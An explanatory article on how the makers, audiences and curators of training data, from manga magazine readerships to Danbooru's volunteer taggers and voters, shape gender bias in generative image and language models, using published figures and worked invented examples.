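# How the makers and audiences of training data shape what generative models produce

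## From a source's makers and audience to a model's output

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other media after training on a large collection of existing examples. People made most of those examples, such as novels, web pages, comics and photographs, often for an audience of a particular age or gender. Other people later chose which examples to include in the training collection. Both groups' choices affect what the model produces, for instance whether its doctors tend to be men or what its cartoon characters look like. The strength of the effect, and whose choices caused it, vary from source to source.

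A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text so far. An image generator turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Most current ones are diffusion or flow-based models (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026, *MONET*). One component turns the prompt into a list of numbers. Another starts from random noise and uses those numbers to guide it as it removes the noise step by step, until a picture remains. Image generators train on captioned images, so whoever writes the captions influences which words later produce which pictures.

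### Five groups of people

The makers of a weekly magazine for teenage girls, for example, are the people who write, draw and photograph it, nearly all of them adults and some of them men. Its intended audience is girls aged thirteen to seventeen, because the publisher markets it to them. Its actual audience is everyone who reads it, including many of those girls but also younger sisters, brothers and patients in waiting rooms. The depicted people are the ones on its pages, and many of them will be young men if the editors like boy bands.

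Selectors get involved when the magazine is turned into data. Suppose a collector scans forty old covers and uploads them to a website, a moderator deletes the blurred ones, and visitors vote for their favourites. These people decide which covers a training set can contain and which count as good, and they may be neither teenagers nor girls.

Someone who counted the faces on the covers would find plenty of men, and might wrongly conclude that men made or read the magazine. Knowing that the publisher aims at girls doesn't show who voted either. Even the selectors' choices can reflect someone else's values. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that managers or clients often choose the values that paid raters apply.

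### From publication to prompt

By the time a source is published, it reflects both its makers and the audience they wanted to please. According to Ziems and colleagues, an active minority of users produces most of the web's content, and Western, educated and rich populations are over-represented in that minority.

Scraping, the automatic copying of material from the web, also skews training data. Most developers of language models get at least some of their data from Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly web snapshots. Its crawler follows links from a list of addresses that contributors first compiled in 2008. It is weighted towards wikis, news sites and blogs, and heavily towards English.

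The next step is filtering. A quality filter is a rule or model that discards scraped items judged to be poor, and it can greatly change the balance between sources. Aubin and colleagues started with 2.9 billion image–text pairs and kept 103.8 million. They removed small, unsafe, duplicate and watermarked images, as well as images from stock-photo agencies. In the two largest web scrapes, they also removed every image with an automatic aesthetic score below 5. Two collections from the photo-sharing site Flickr grew from about 0.8% of the pairs to about 18%. Decisions about image quality and about which sources needed stricter checks therefore increased the weight of Flickr's photographers in the dataset more than twentyfold.

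Filtering can also continue during training. For *Nucleus-Image* (2026), the company Nucleus AI sorted about 700 million images into five quality tiers and gave the best images the most weight late in training. For real photographs and drawings, the tiers depended partly on an aesthetic score that the company calibrated against human ratings. The raters' taste therefore affected both whether an image entered the dataset and how often the model trained on it.

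Images used for training also need text to describe them, and for years dataset builders took it from alt text, the description attached to an image in a web page's code. Alt text is meant for users of assistive technologies, which cannot interpret an image directly and present the text instead (Accessibility Insights, *image-alt*). It may come from a shop assistant, a blogger or publishing software, and it is often missing. WebAIM's (2025) annual accessibility survey of a million popular home pages found no alt text on 18.5% of their images. Of the images that had alt text, 13.4% had questionable or repetitive text, such as a file name or the word "image". Other archives, such as the anime-style art site Danbooru, rely on tags from volunteers.

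Many developers now replace alt text with machine-generated captions. *GPIC* (2026), a corpus of 100 million images, does so because alt text is "often unavailable, noisy, or weakly aligned with image content". Aubin and colleagues used four captioning models because a single one would impose its phrasing on the whole dataset. Machine captions weaken one link between makers and output, because the picture still shows what its maker drew but the maker's words for it may be gone. A prompt now has to match the captioning model's vocabulary.

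Developers commonly use CLIP, a type of model, to score how well a text matches an image. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for texts, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's numbers are close to those of its own text and far from those of every other text in the same batch. After training, the closeness of the two lists serves as the score. The pipeline in *Nucleus-Image* keeps an image's web text if it scores above 0.65, has a model improve the text if it scores between 0.30 and 0.65, and has a model write a new caption if it scores below 0.30. Developers also use CLIP to guide image generators.

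Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms, with at most 20,000 pairs per term. They started that list with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors therefore unknowingly helped decide what CLIP learned to recognise, and any filter that relies on CLIP passes on their influence.

Training runs in stages, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for all of them in *Olmo 3*. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining, the long first stage on a broad mix of text, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining used a further 100 billion tokens, concentrated on code, mathematics and general knowledge, and a shorter stage prepared the model for long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues a text but has had little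 practice in answering requests.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant with preferred behaviour, and it usually begins with fine-tuning on example answers. In Olmo 3, this is followed by training on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and by reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards answers that a program can verify. The people who make the selections at this stage can be very few. Ziems and colleagues cite a safety dataset from Peking University in which 28 annotators supplied the preferences.

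Image generators can go through the same sequence. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), for example, lists pre-training, mid-training, and post-training that includes fine-tuning and learning from human feedback. Developers often use human ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a picture, and then tune the generator to produce pictures that score highly. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compared the scores that five widely used reward models gave to pictures differing mainly in race or gender presentation. Each model consistently favoured certain groups. When the researchers optimised pictures to score highly on two of these models, initially varied subjects tended to become White. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnicity biases to the preference datasets used to train reward models, and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image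 Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that reward models also favour good-looking people. Such tuning is optional, and Nucleus AI released its generator without it.

Finally, the user's prompt determines which part of this material matters for a given output. A request for a kitchen and a request for an anime heroine draw on different sources, made by and for different people.

### Share, association and PMI

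Representation share is the fraction of items in a dataset, or of a model's outputs, that show a given group. Association is how strongly a group appears with a word or theme, regardless of how common the group is overall. For example, women can be rare in a dataset but still be strongly associated with nursing.

*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures bias in both representation and association. For representation, it uses the gap between a group's share and a target share. If the target is half men and half women, and 80% of the images show men, the gap is 30 percentage points. The paper leaves the target open because the right one depends on the use. For association, it compares how often a label such as "pilot" occurs among items that show the group and among items that do not.

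Another common measure of association is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than chance would give:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a) is the fraction of items that contain a, and P(a and b) is the fraction that contain both. PMI is zero if a and b are independent, positive if they occur together more often than they would if independent, and negative if less often. PMI is unreliable for rare words because a few items can change it a lot. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used PMI to find the topics most typical of each group in a large set of web images. Auto racing, for instance, ranked near the top for men who appear White. Gender in such work is perceived gender, which a viewer or classifier assigns from appearance. It may differ from the person's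 own gender, and classifiers introduce further errors.

### How a small source can dominate a prompt

A source's size in the corpus is a poor guide to its influence on a particular prompt. To a first approximation,

influence of source s on a prompt ∝ (share of s in the corpus) × (how often s matches the prompt)

Dividing each source's product by the sum of all the products gives the fraction of matching items that each source supplies.

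In an invented example, a corpus holds a million images. A fan-art archive contributes 1% of them, and half of its images have the word "anime" in their captions. The other 99% are general web images, of which 0.1% have that word. Women appear in 80% of the archive's images and 45% of the web images, and within each source that share is the same whether or not the caption contains "anime".

| | Fan-art archive | General web | Whole corpus |
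|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Images with "anime" in the caption | 5,000 | 990 | 5,990 |
| Fraction of all "anime" images | 83% | 17% | 100% |
| Women, among all images | 80% | 45% | 45% |
| Women, among "anime" images | 80% | 45% | 74% |

The archive makes up only 1% of the corpus but supplies about 83% of the "anime" images. The expected share of women for an "anime" prompt is therefore 0.83 × 80% + 0.17 × 45%, or about 74%. Across the whole corpus the share stays at about 45%, so an audit of overall representation would barely detect the archive's effect.

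The result is sensitive to how often captions on the general web use the word "anime". If 1% of general web images had it in their captions instead of 0.1%, the archive would supply only about a third of the matching images, and the expected share of women would fall to 57%. Similarly, if a captioning model used "illustration" where fans wrote "anime", the archive's influence would shift from prompts for "anime" to prompts for "illustration", even though the pictures were the same.

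The example also shows that mixing sources can by itself create an association. Inside each source, "anime" and women are independent, so their PMI is zero. In the pooled corpus, women are 1.64 times as common among "anime" images as among images in general, which gives a PMI of about 0.49 with natural logarithms. This happens because one archive uses the word often and happens to contain many pictures of women. An analyst with only the pooled data might infer instead that people across the web connect the word with women.

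### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts training items, so it predicts a model's outputs only if the model reproduces the mix of items that match the prompt. Real models do not reproduce that mix exactly.

Models generalise between sources. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which pilots are as often women as men. CLIP might still associate pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. Even so, Girrbach and colleagues could predict 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, just from how often words and perceived gender occur together in the images and captions. Indirect links like the one between cockpits and men, which they did not model, may account for some of the rest.

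Post-training can shift outputs in a direction its data do not obviously suggest. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of a small Olmo 3 model write 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the worker's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model split an occupation evenly, the final increase would put women in about 76% of the stories about it. Yet the fine-tuning data contained only 7.7% more female than male words, and most mentions of these occupations in that data were male.

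The first jump should be read with some caution because the base model cannot follow instructions and had to complete a first-person text instead. The later versions all received the same kind of prompt, but the uncertainty ranges for their three figures overlap. The ranking of occupations stayed largely the same, with carpenters the least likely to be women and secretaries the most likely.

In the same experiment, a sampling setting unrelated to the training data also affected the gender of characters. A language model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Gadhia and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and found that an increase of one standard deviation, about 0.3, reduced the odds of a female character by 29%.

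Post-training also makes outputs more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two fully post-trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. The loss varied with the training data. Fine-tuning on answers from just two other models removed 62% of the variety, while at the same stage a version with more mixed fine-tuning data had 38% less variety than the base model. These results are for text, but if an image generator narrowed in a similar way, the share of women in the "anime" example could rise from 74% to much closer to 100%.

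## Japanese comics sold by age and gender

Publishers of Japanese comics, or manga, state their intended audience more plainly than most creative industries do. They sort their magazines into shōnen (for boys), shōjo (for girls), seinen (for young men, though older men read them too) and josei (for women), with a further group for small children. Because these labels are easy to look up, it is easy to read too much into them. For example, knowing that an image generator was trained on a lot of shōnen manga is not enough to conclude that it will draw mostly boys.

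### How a comic gets its label

A manga usually appears in instalments in a magazine, alongside many other series, before the publisher collects it into books. It takes its category from the magazine. Every series in a boys' magazine is shōnen, whether it is about boxing or first love, and nobody has to examine the story or survey its readers to apply the label. Hirohiko Araki's *JoJo's Bizarre Adventure* was shōnen when it ran in *Weekly Shōnen Jump*, a boys' magazine, but a later part, *JoJolion*, was seinen because it ran in *Ultra Jump*, which the same publisher sells to men.

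Japanese magazines for young people were divided by gender before they ran comics. *Shōnen Sekai*, founded in 1895, was nominally for both boys and girls, but its editors mostly chose subjects they thought would interest boys. Publishers launched the first magazines just for girls in 1902, and the shōnen magazines then began to cater only to boys. Boys' magazines started running comics in 1907. Seinen became a separate category around 1970, and the oldest of the women's titles that still report their print runs dates from 1977.

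Even Shueisha, which publishes *Jump*, now uses the word "shōnen" loosely. The company issues guides for potential advertisers. Its *Media Guide 2013* (2013) reported how much New Year's gift money *Jump*'s readers received and which games consoles they played on, information useful for advertising to boys. The headline in its *Media Guide 2021* (2021) presented *Jump* as a boys' magazine that people of any age and either sex can enjoy.

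### Print runs by category

The Japanese Magazine Publishers Association releases average print runs every three months. Its figures for July to September 2026 cover 50 manga magazines. The table groups the magazines by the category usually given to them and shows the combined print run for each category.

| Category | Magazines | Combined print run per issue | Share of copies | Largest magazine |
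|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys (shōnen) | 11 | 1,784,000 | 48% | *Weekly Shōnen Jump*, 1,035,455 |
| Men (seinen) | 15 | 1,079,000 | 29% | *Weekly Young Jump*, 210,273 |
| Girls (shōjo) | 12 | 358,000 | 10% | *Ribon*, 89,333 |
| Women (josei) | 7 | 150,000 | 4% | *Office You*, 30,000 |
| Between girls and women | 2 | 32,000 | 1% | *Dessert*, 19,000 |
| Children | 3 | 303,000 | 8% | *CoroCoro Comic*, 220,033 |

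Magazines for boys and men make up 77% of the copies, and *Jump* alone makes up 28%. Some of the boundaries between categories are arbitrary, such as counting *CoroCoro Comic* as a children's magazine but its sister *CoroCoro Ichiban* as a boys' one. The totals also understate the weeklies because they count a single issue of each magazine. *Jump*'s print run per issue is almost twelve times *Ribon*'s, but *Jump* is weekly and *Ribon* monthly, so over a month the ratio is nearly fifty to one.

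Circulation is also shrinking. *Jump* averaged 985,000 copies for April to June 2026, its first average below a million since official figures began, according to News On Japan's *Weekly Shonen Jump Circulation Falls Below 1 Million for First Time*. It recovered slightly in the following quarter but remains far below its record of 6.53 million, set in December 1994.

Much of the reading has moved to phones, and print runs don't count it. Sales of digital comics in Japan reached ¥512.2 billion in 2024, six times the 2014 figure, according to Nippon.com's *“Shōnen Jump” Print Circulation Drops Below 1 Million* (2026). In early 2021, Shueisha's app *Shōnen Jump+* had about 4 million users a week, while the magazine had averaged 1.52 million printed copies over the previous year. *Manga Mee*, the same company's app for women, had 2 million users a month when *Ribon* was printing 133,000 copies.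 The app figures can't be compared directly because one is weekly and the other monthly, but each is large enough that the table can't be used to measure how much men and women read.

### Who reads the magazines

In 2013 Shueisha put *Jump*'s readers at 79.8% male and 20.2% female. Sherman (2020) noted in *Shueisha Reveals 2019 Circulation Numbers for Manga Magazines* that the company's 2020 guide gave no gender split for *Jump*. The 2021 guide gives none either, although it mentions that women have joined the readership in recent years. According to Shueisha's advertising guide *媒体資料* (2019), between 75% and 79% of users of the *Shōnen Jump+* app are male.

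The label therefore matches the gender of most readers, but one in five is an exception, which is too many to infer an individual's gender from the magazine. The share of women also varies between magazines from the same publisher. In 2013 women were 5% of the readers of *Ultra Jump* and 31% of those of *Jump Kai*, another monthly.

A minority of a large magazine's readers can also outnumber all the readers of a small one. If women and girls still made up a fifth of *Jump*'s print readers in 2026, and each copy had one reader, there would be about 209,000 of them, more than twice the print run of *Ribon*. In *Japanese girls love Shonen Jump*, Bertschy (2005) reported that 61.9% of female readers in elementary and middle school named *Jump* as their favourite magazine outside the shōjo category. Because the question excluded shōjo magazines, it can't show that these readers preferred *Jump*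 to them. A 2006 survey of female manga readers did include shōjo magazines, and *Jump* still came first.

Readers' ages match a magazine's label less well than their gender does. In Shueisha's 2021 figures, 53.2% of *Jump*'s readers were 19 or older and only 34% were between 13 and 18. About half of the 3,725 app users who answered a survey were company employees. The fit varies among shōjo (girls') magazines. Two thirds of *Ribon*'s readers were in the upper years of elementary school, the publisher's target audience. *Bessatsu Margaret* is for girls in middle and high school, yet 56.2% of its readers were 24 or older.

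These figures are probably older than the guides they appear in. The age breakdowns for *Ultra Jump* and *Saikyō Jump* in the 2021 guide match those in the 2013 guide to the last decimal, although *Ultra Jump*'s average print run fell from 65,000 to 20,000 in between. Such a large drop would likely have changed the mix of readers at least slightly, so Shueisha probably reprinted an old survey. The guides are also meant to sell advertising, which gives the publisher some interest in showing a broad readership with money to spend.

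### Who makes the comics, and whom they draw

Women have drawn for boys' magazines with increasing success since the 1980s. Rumiko Takahashi made her name in *Weekly Shōnen Sunday*, Hiromu Arakawa drew *Fullmetal Alchemist* for a boys' monthly, and Kazue Kato's *Blue Exorcist* runs in *Jump Square*. Men drew much of the early shōjo (girls') manga, including Osamu Tezuka's *Princess Knight*. Editors also count as makers because they commission and shape the series. Most of the editors-in-chief Shueisha listed for its girls' and women's comics in 2021 appear to have been men, judging by their first names, which are weak evidence.

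Readers also have some say. *Jump*'s editor-in-chief told advertisers that the magazine analyses its reader questionnaires thoroughly, and the app ranks series in real time by how many readers press an approval button after a chapter. The readers who respond are selectors in the sense used here, and they may not be typical of the readership.

A magazine's target readership doesn't determine who appears in its stories. *The Promised Neverland*, which ran in the boys' magazine *Jump*, has a girl as its main character. *My Love Story!!*, which ran in the girls' magazine *Bessatsu Margaret*, is about a huge, burly schoolboy. *Comic High!*, which Futabasha launched in 2004, offered "shōjo" (girls') manga to men aged 18 to 35. One of its series, *Girl Friends*, is about two schoolgirls who fall in love, and a reader who saw it outside the magazine could easily mistake it for a girls' comic.

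Drawing style is not a dependable clue either. From the 1980s, artists in boys' magazines adopted the large eyes that shōjo manga used to convey emotion, as well as its montages of several panels. They also gave female characters larger roles. An image model could therefore have learned to draw large-eyed heroines from either boys' or girls' comics.

There seems to be no published count of male and female characters, or of their ages, across the four categories. The closest work is *Autoras de manga shōnen* (Antúnez Mosteirin, 2022), an undergraduate thesis from Barcelona that compares how female and male authors of boys' manga treat their characters. The comparison is relevant to whether an author's gender matters, but it can't be used to estimate the share of male and female characters in shōnen as a whole.

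Without a count of the female characters in each category, the labels can't predict their overall share. As in the earlier fan-art example, the overall share is an average of the shares within each category, weighted by how many of the characters each category supplies. At best, the labels supply the weights. In an invented collection, 60% of the characters come from boys' comics and 40% from girls' comics. If 30% of the characters in the boys' comics and 60% of those in the girls' comics are female, the overall share is 42%. If the labels stay the same but the shares are 55% and 45%, the overall share is 51%, and the boys' comics have a higher share of female characters than the girls' comics.

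Print runs don't measure how much a comic contributes to a training set, because a set that contained a chapter of *Jump* would normally contain it once, however many copies the publisher printed. A large readership has a more indirect effect, for instance through the pictures that fans draw of their favourite characters and post to archives such as Danbooru.

### Manga109

Copyright limits which manga researchers can lawfully share. *Building a Manga Dataset "Manga109" with Annotations for Multimedia Applications* (Aizawa, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of 109 volumes, or 21,142 pages, by 94 professional authors who all gave permission for academic use. The researchers, at the University of Tokyo, got these permissions with the help of Ken Akamatsu, a manga author whose company runs Manga Library Z, an online archive with thousands of out-of-print titles. They chose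 volumes from the archive to cover a wide range of genres and years.

A series that was still in print therefore had little chance of being included, however popular it was. The dates reflect this, with seven volumes from the 1970s, 24 from the 1980s, 45 from the 1990s, 32 from the 2000s and just one from the 2010s. When companies asked to use the collection, Aizawa and colleagues went back to the comics' authors, and 75 of them agreed. The version for industry has 87 volumes, a fifth fewer than the original, because of decisions unrelated to the drawings.

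The published breakdown is by decade and genre, and genre is a poor guide to readership. Humour is the largest genre with 15 volumes, followed by science fiction with 14, and romance and romantic comedy with 13 each. Romantic comedies run in both boys' and girls' magazines, so genre doesn't identify the audience even for those 13. Identifying each volume's audience would require tracing it to the magazine that first published it.

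That work might be worth doing, because Manga109 already contains most of what a count of characters needs. Over almost a year, 72 annotators drew boxes around faces, bodies, panels and text, and a second group then checked every page. The result includes 118,715 faces and 157,152 bodies, each labeled with one of 2,979 character names. The annotations do not include gender or age, but a team could judge both for each named character and then calculate the shares across all the faces. Each character judged would account for about 40 faces on average. The team could then compare the shares of characters with the shares of faces, since a comic may have as many women as men in its cast and still show the men far more often.

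The team would be recording perceived gender, and it would need a rule for comics whose main characters are dogs or cats, because the annotators drew boxes around those faces too. Its results would describe out-of-print comics, mostly from before 2000, which may differ a good deal from what *Jump* or *Ribon* publishes now.

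## Danbooru and the anime image models trained on it

Danbooru is an English-language website where fans collect and label anime-style pictures. It started in 2005 as a place for a group of friends to store images they liked, and by the end of 2025 it held more than 10 million. Developers of anime image generators often train on it because volunteers have described each picture in detail, usually with dozens of labels.

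Danbooru bars commercially published manga, so a developer who trains on it gets hardly any pages from *Weekly Shōnen Jump* or *Ribon*. Most of the collection is fan art of characters from existing series, drawn by fans and selected by other fans. Whether a comic ran in a boys' or a girls' magazine can therefore affect the model mainly through what fans choose to draw and which drawings other fans choose to keep.

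### One picture's route to a model

Danbooru's users frown on artists who upload their own work, because they think artists are biased judges of its quality. As a result, most pictures are there because somebody other than the artist liked them. For example, a fan in Texas might find a drawing of a manga character that a woman in Osaka posted on Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists show their work, and upload a copy without asking her. Pixiv and Twitter are the biggest sources of Danbooru's pictures, according to Fanlore's *Danbooru*, an article in a volunteer-written wiki about fan culture.

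The upload then waits up to three days for a user with the rank of approver to accept it. If none does, the site "deletes" it, which means hiding it from normal searches. Uploads by users with the rank of contributor skip the queue. Users can earn either rank by posting a lot of art and having little of it deleted. Approvers are therefore people whose own uploads earlier approvers liked, so a preference that the first approvers shared could last a long time.

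Volunteers on Danbooru tag each picture with its characters, series, artist and visible contents. They may tag a character's long hair, but may not tag her as "awesome" or "sexy". The site's tag guide, which *danbooru wiki 2026* reproduces as of April 2026, rejects the tag "vip_quality" as "too subjective" and tells users to sort by score instead, which is a picture's upvotes minus its downvotes.

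Next, people copy the site for machine learning. One recent copy, Nyanko Devs' *Danbooru2026*, has more than 11 million images, 4.5 million more than the 2023 edition. Other archives copy Danbooru too. Gelbooru, which grew out of the same software, automatically imports every Danbooru post, so the approvers' decisions also affect datasets that developers collect from other sites.

Finally, a developer turns each picture's record into a caption. Park, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Illustrious*, published the format they used for an anime image generator of that name from the company Onoma AI. They took the order of the tags from NovelAI, a commercial image service that also trained on Danbooru. The swordswoman's caption might look like this:

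| Part of the caption | Example | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1girl | Taggers |
| Character | the swordswoman's name | Taggers |
| Rating | general | The uploader, whom others can correct |
| Description | long hair, sword, smile | Taggers |
| Artist | the artist's pen name | Taggers |
| Score band | best quality | Voters, with cut-offs set by the developers |
| Year band | newest | The date, with cut-offs set by the developers |

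The artist who decided everything in the picture did not write any of its caption. The model never trains on any title she gave the drawing on Pixiv.

Danbooru's tags have also spread beyond the site, partly because programs trained on its pictures now tag other images automatically. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) used a taxonomy of 35,559 Danbooru tags to map the training captions of models that hobbyists share online.

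### Who is in the pictures

The best-documented copy is *Danbooru2021*, which the writer Gwern Branwen prepared for machine learning. It covers uploads from May 2005 to the end of 2021 and has 4.9 million images with 162 million tags, or about 33 per image. The most common tags include "1girl", "solo", "long_hair", "breasts", "blush" and "smile".

The tag "1girl" means that a picture shows exactly one female character, of any age. A picture of one man and one woman gets both "1girl" and "1boy". Counts for both tags appear in two lists, *Danbooru Full Wiki Dataset*, which dates from June 2024, and *selected tags*, which is undated but earlier.

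| | Earlier list | June 2024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts tagged "1girl" | 4,063,121 | 5,442,850 | 1,379,729 |
| Posts tagged "1boy" | 839,773 | 1,225,534 | 385,761 |
| "1girl" posts per "1boy" post | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

The earlier list also counts posts by rating. If every post has one rating, these counts add up to about 5.7 million posts, of which 71% had the tag "1girl" and 15% had "1boy". In June 2024, 1.39 million posts had the tag "multiple_girls", while the equivalent tag for boys had fewer than 815,000, since it was not among the 50 most common. By April 2026, the site's most common tag had 7.78 million posts. It was probably still "1girl", which led the list in 2024.

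The imbalance seems to be shrinking slowly, since posts added between the two lists have a lower ratio than older ones. That fits a remark on Fanlore that art focused on men has grown in volume and acceptance. But volunteers also add tags to old pictures, so the last column does not exactly describe new uploads.

Park and colleagues say the imbalance mirrors anime and manga, where female characters are often more prominent. They give no figures, and many of the pictures don't come from manga. Fanlore's examples of lasting favourites on the site are the game series Touhou, Kantai Collection and Idolmaster, and Vocaloid, a brand of singing software with cartoon mascots. Touhou, which the tag guide describes as having "a large cast of girls and almost no male characters", had 1.04 million posts in April 2026, almost a tenth of the archive.

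Touhou explains only a small part of the gap. It had 868,163 posts in June 2024. Even if all of them were tagged "1girl" and none "1boy", removing them would still leave 3.7 "1girl" posts for each "1boy" post.

The rest could come from the artists, if they draw women more often, or from the uploaders, if they pick pictures of women out of a more balanced supply. Uploaders have many pictures to choose from, since Pixiv alone had more than 115 million illustrations and comics in January 2024, over ten times as many as Danbooru has now. Danbooru's tag counts alone can't separate the two explanations, but a researcher could do so by taking a random sample of Pixiv's pictures of a particular series and comparing its share of women with the share in Danbooru's pictures of the same series.

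Little of the art on Danbooru is official. In the April 2026 guide, the tag for scans from posters, art books and magazines had 92,479 posts, under 1% of the total. The tag "comic" had 679,331, or about 6%, but it covers web comics and fan-made comics. About 13% of pictures were not fan art, because the artist invented the character or drew only scenery.

Gender tags on Danbooru do not always match perceived gender. According to Fanlore, the site's policy is to tag characters by "biological sex", so Bridget, a trans woman in the game series *Guilty Gear*, gets the tag for a boy. The site also has a tag for male characters who look female, which appears on 71,934 posts. Counting by appearance would probably give even fewer men than counting by tags.

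The tags are less useful for age, because "1girl" covers both schoolgirls and grandmothers, though some tags do record it. In April 2026, 196,777 posts had a tag for sexual or suggestive drawings of girls who look preadolescent, and 27,959 had the equivalent tag for boys. Taggers apply both based on appearance, regardless of the character's age in the story. A developer can use these tags to remove such drawings from a model's training data, but will miss any that the volunteers failed to label.

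Danbooru allows pornography and relies on ratings instead of a ban. Branwen gives the 2021 shares as 77% safe, 15% questionable and 10% explicit, which are approximate because they add up to 102%. "Safe" included swimsuits. The site now divides its milder pictures into "general" and "sensitive" (mildly suggestive). In the earlier tag list, 12% of posts are general and 66% are sensitive. The 66% is not a reliable measure of how much of the archive is suggestive, because the letter "s" stood for "safe" in the old data and the figure may include many old pictures that nobody has rated again.

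### The missing male doctor

Park and colleagues built Illustrious by further training Stable Diffusion XL, a general image generator. They trained the first version on 7.5 million images with Danbooru's own tags. They noticed that it did better with female characters than male ones, and published an example in which it mishandled the prompt "1boy, doctor, masterpiece, looking at viewer".

They offer two explanations. One is that Danbooru has far fewer pictures of men than of women. The other is that "doctor" is also a character's name on the site, so pictures of that character and pictures of physicians have the same word in their tags.

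A shortage of men cannot fully explain the failure. If 15% of the 7.5 million training images had the tag "1boy", the model trained on more than a million of them, which is plenty for learning what "1boy" looks like. Pictures of male physicians may still have been rare, particularly if most pictures with the word "doctor" showed the character. Park and colleagues do not report testing the prompt "1boy, teacher", which would help distinguish the two explanations. It should have worked if the shared name was to blame, and failed if the model had trouble with men in any occupation.

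For later versions, they removed what they call "unfocused annotations" and added generated images with new captions. They report that this solved the problem, but their evidence is a single picture of a male doctor. They give no success rate for either version. They also trained the later versions on more images, at higher resolution and with different captions, so it isn't clear which change helped.

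Another of their training choices suggests how a model comes to have a default gender. Developers often leave out some of a picture's tags at random during training, so that the model also works with short prompts. Park and colleagues found that when they did this with sexual tags, the model sometimes produced sexual pictures that nobody had asked for. This happened because a nude picture whose caption does not mention nudity teaches the model that nudity can appear without a request. They therefore always kept those tags, so that users could avoid such pictures by leaving the tags out of their prompts.

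The same applies to gender. If training sometimes drops the tag "1girl" from a picture of a female doctor, the picture becomes an example of "doctor" with no gender specified. Danbooru has more than four "1girl" posts for every "1boy" post, so a prompt that doesn't specify gender will tend to produce a woman. Adding "1boy" should counteract this, but only to the extent that the model has learned to combine that tag with the rest of the prompt.

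### How votes become prompt words

Danbooru's guide sends anyone interested in quality to the scores. Park and colleagues turned those scores back into words and put them in the captions. They ranked the pictures by score and divided them into six bands:

| Label in the caption | Position in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Worst quality | lowest 8% |
| Bad quality | 8% to 20% |
| Average quality | 20% to 60% |
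| Good quality | 60% to 82% |
| Best quality | 82% to 92% |
| Masterpiece | top 8% |

A user who types "masterpiece" is asking for pictures like the ones Danbooru's voters liked best. Disliked pictures still train the model, but under a label that users rarely ask for, because Park and colleagues did not use votes as a filter. They removed as few pictures as they could, and even kept comics and poor drawings that other developers throw out.

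In principle, this could change who appears in the output. In a hypothetical archive, 80% of the pictures show women and 20% show men. If 9% of the pictures of women and 4% of the pictures of men reach the top band, that band contains 8% of the archive, as in Illustrious, and 90% of its pictures show women. If a model reproduced its training mix, adding "masterpiece" to a prompt would cut the share of men from 20% to 10%. If voters treated both kinds of picture alike, the share would stay at 20%.

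According to Fanlore, erotic pictures of men tend to get lower scores than pictures of scantily clad women, which receive "far more votes and favourites", but it gives no numbers. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how Illustrious's quality words change the gender or apparent age of the people it draws, so their effect on both remains a hypothesis. In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 generators and found significant bias in those made for particular art styles. But they asked only for pictures of objects, such as an apple on a table, and their measure of "bias" includes adding objects that the prompt did not mention.

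Scores on Danbooru vary over time and between ratings, and Park and colleagues adjusted for this by ranking pictures within a moving window. If they also ranked each rating separately, that could weaken the effect, because explicit pictures could not fill the top band just by attracting more votes. A gap between men and women within the same rating would remain. Some of the effect of the word "masterpiece" on a picture may also come from Stable Diffusion XL, which trained on general captions before Illustrious existed. In those captions, the word may refer to famous paintings.

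The question would take fairly little work to answer, because *Danbooru Tags Analysis (DuckDB Edition)* (2026) is a public database of each post's upvotes, downvotes, favourites, rating and tags, taken from a copy of the site's records made in May 2026. Using only pictures of one person alone, a researcher could compare what fraction of those tagged "1girl" and of those tagged "1boy" reach the top 8%, matching the pictures by year and rating. Comparing characters from the same series would also help, since a picture of a popular character may collect votes simply because more people search for her.

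That would show whether the label is associated with women in the data. To find out whether it changes the output, the researcher would have to generate several hundred pictures from prompts that leave gender open, such as "doctor, solo", once with "masterpiece" and once without, and count the men in each set. Park and colleagues' published example had "masterpiece" in the prompt. Without a version that left it out, nobody can tell whether the word contributed to the failure.

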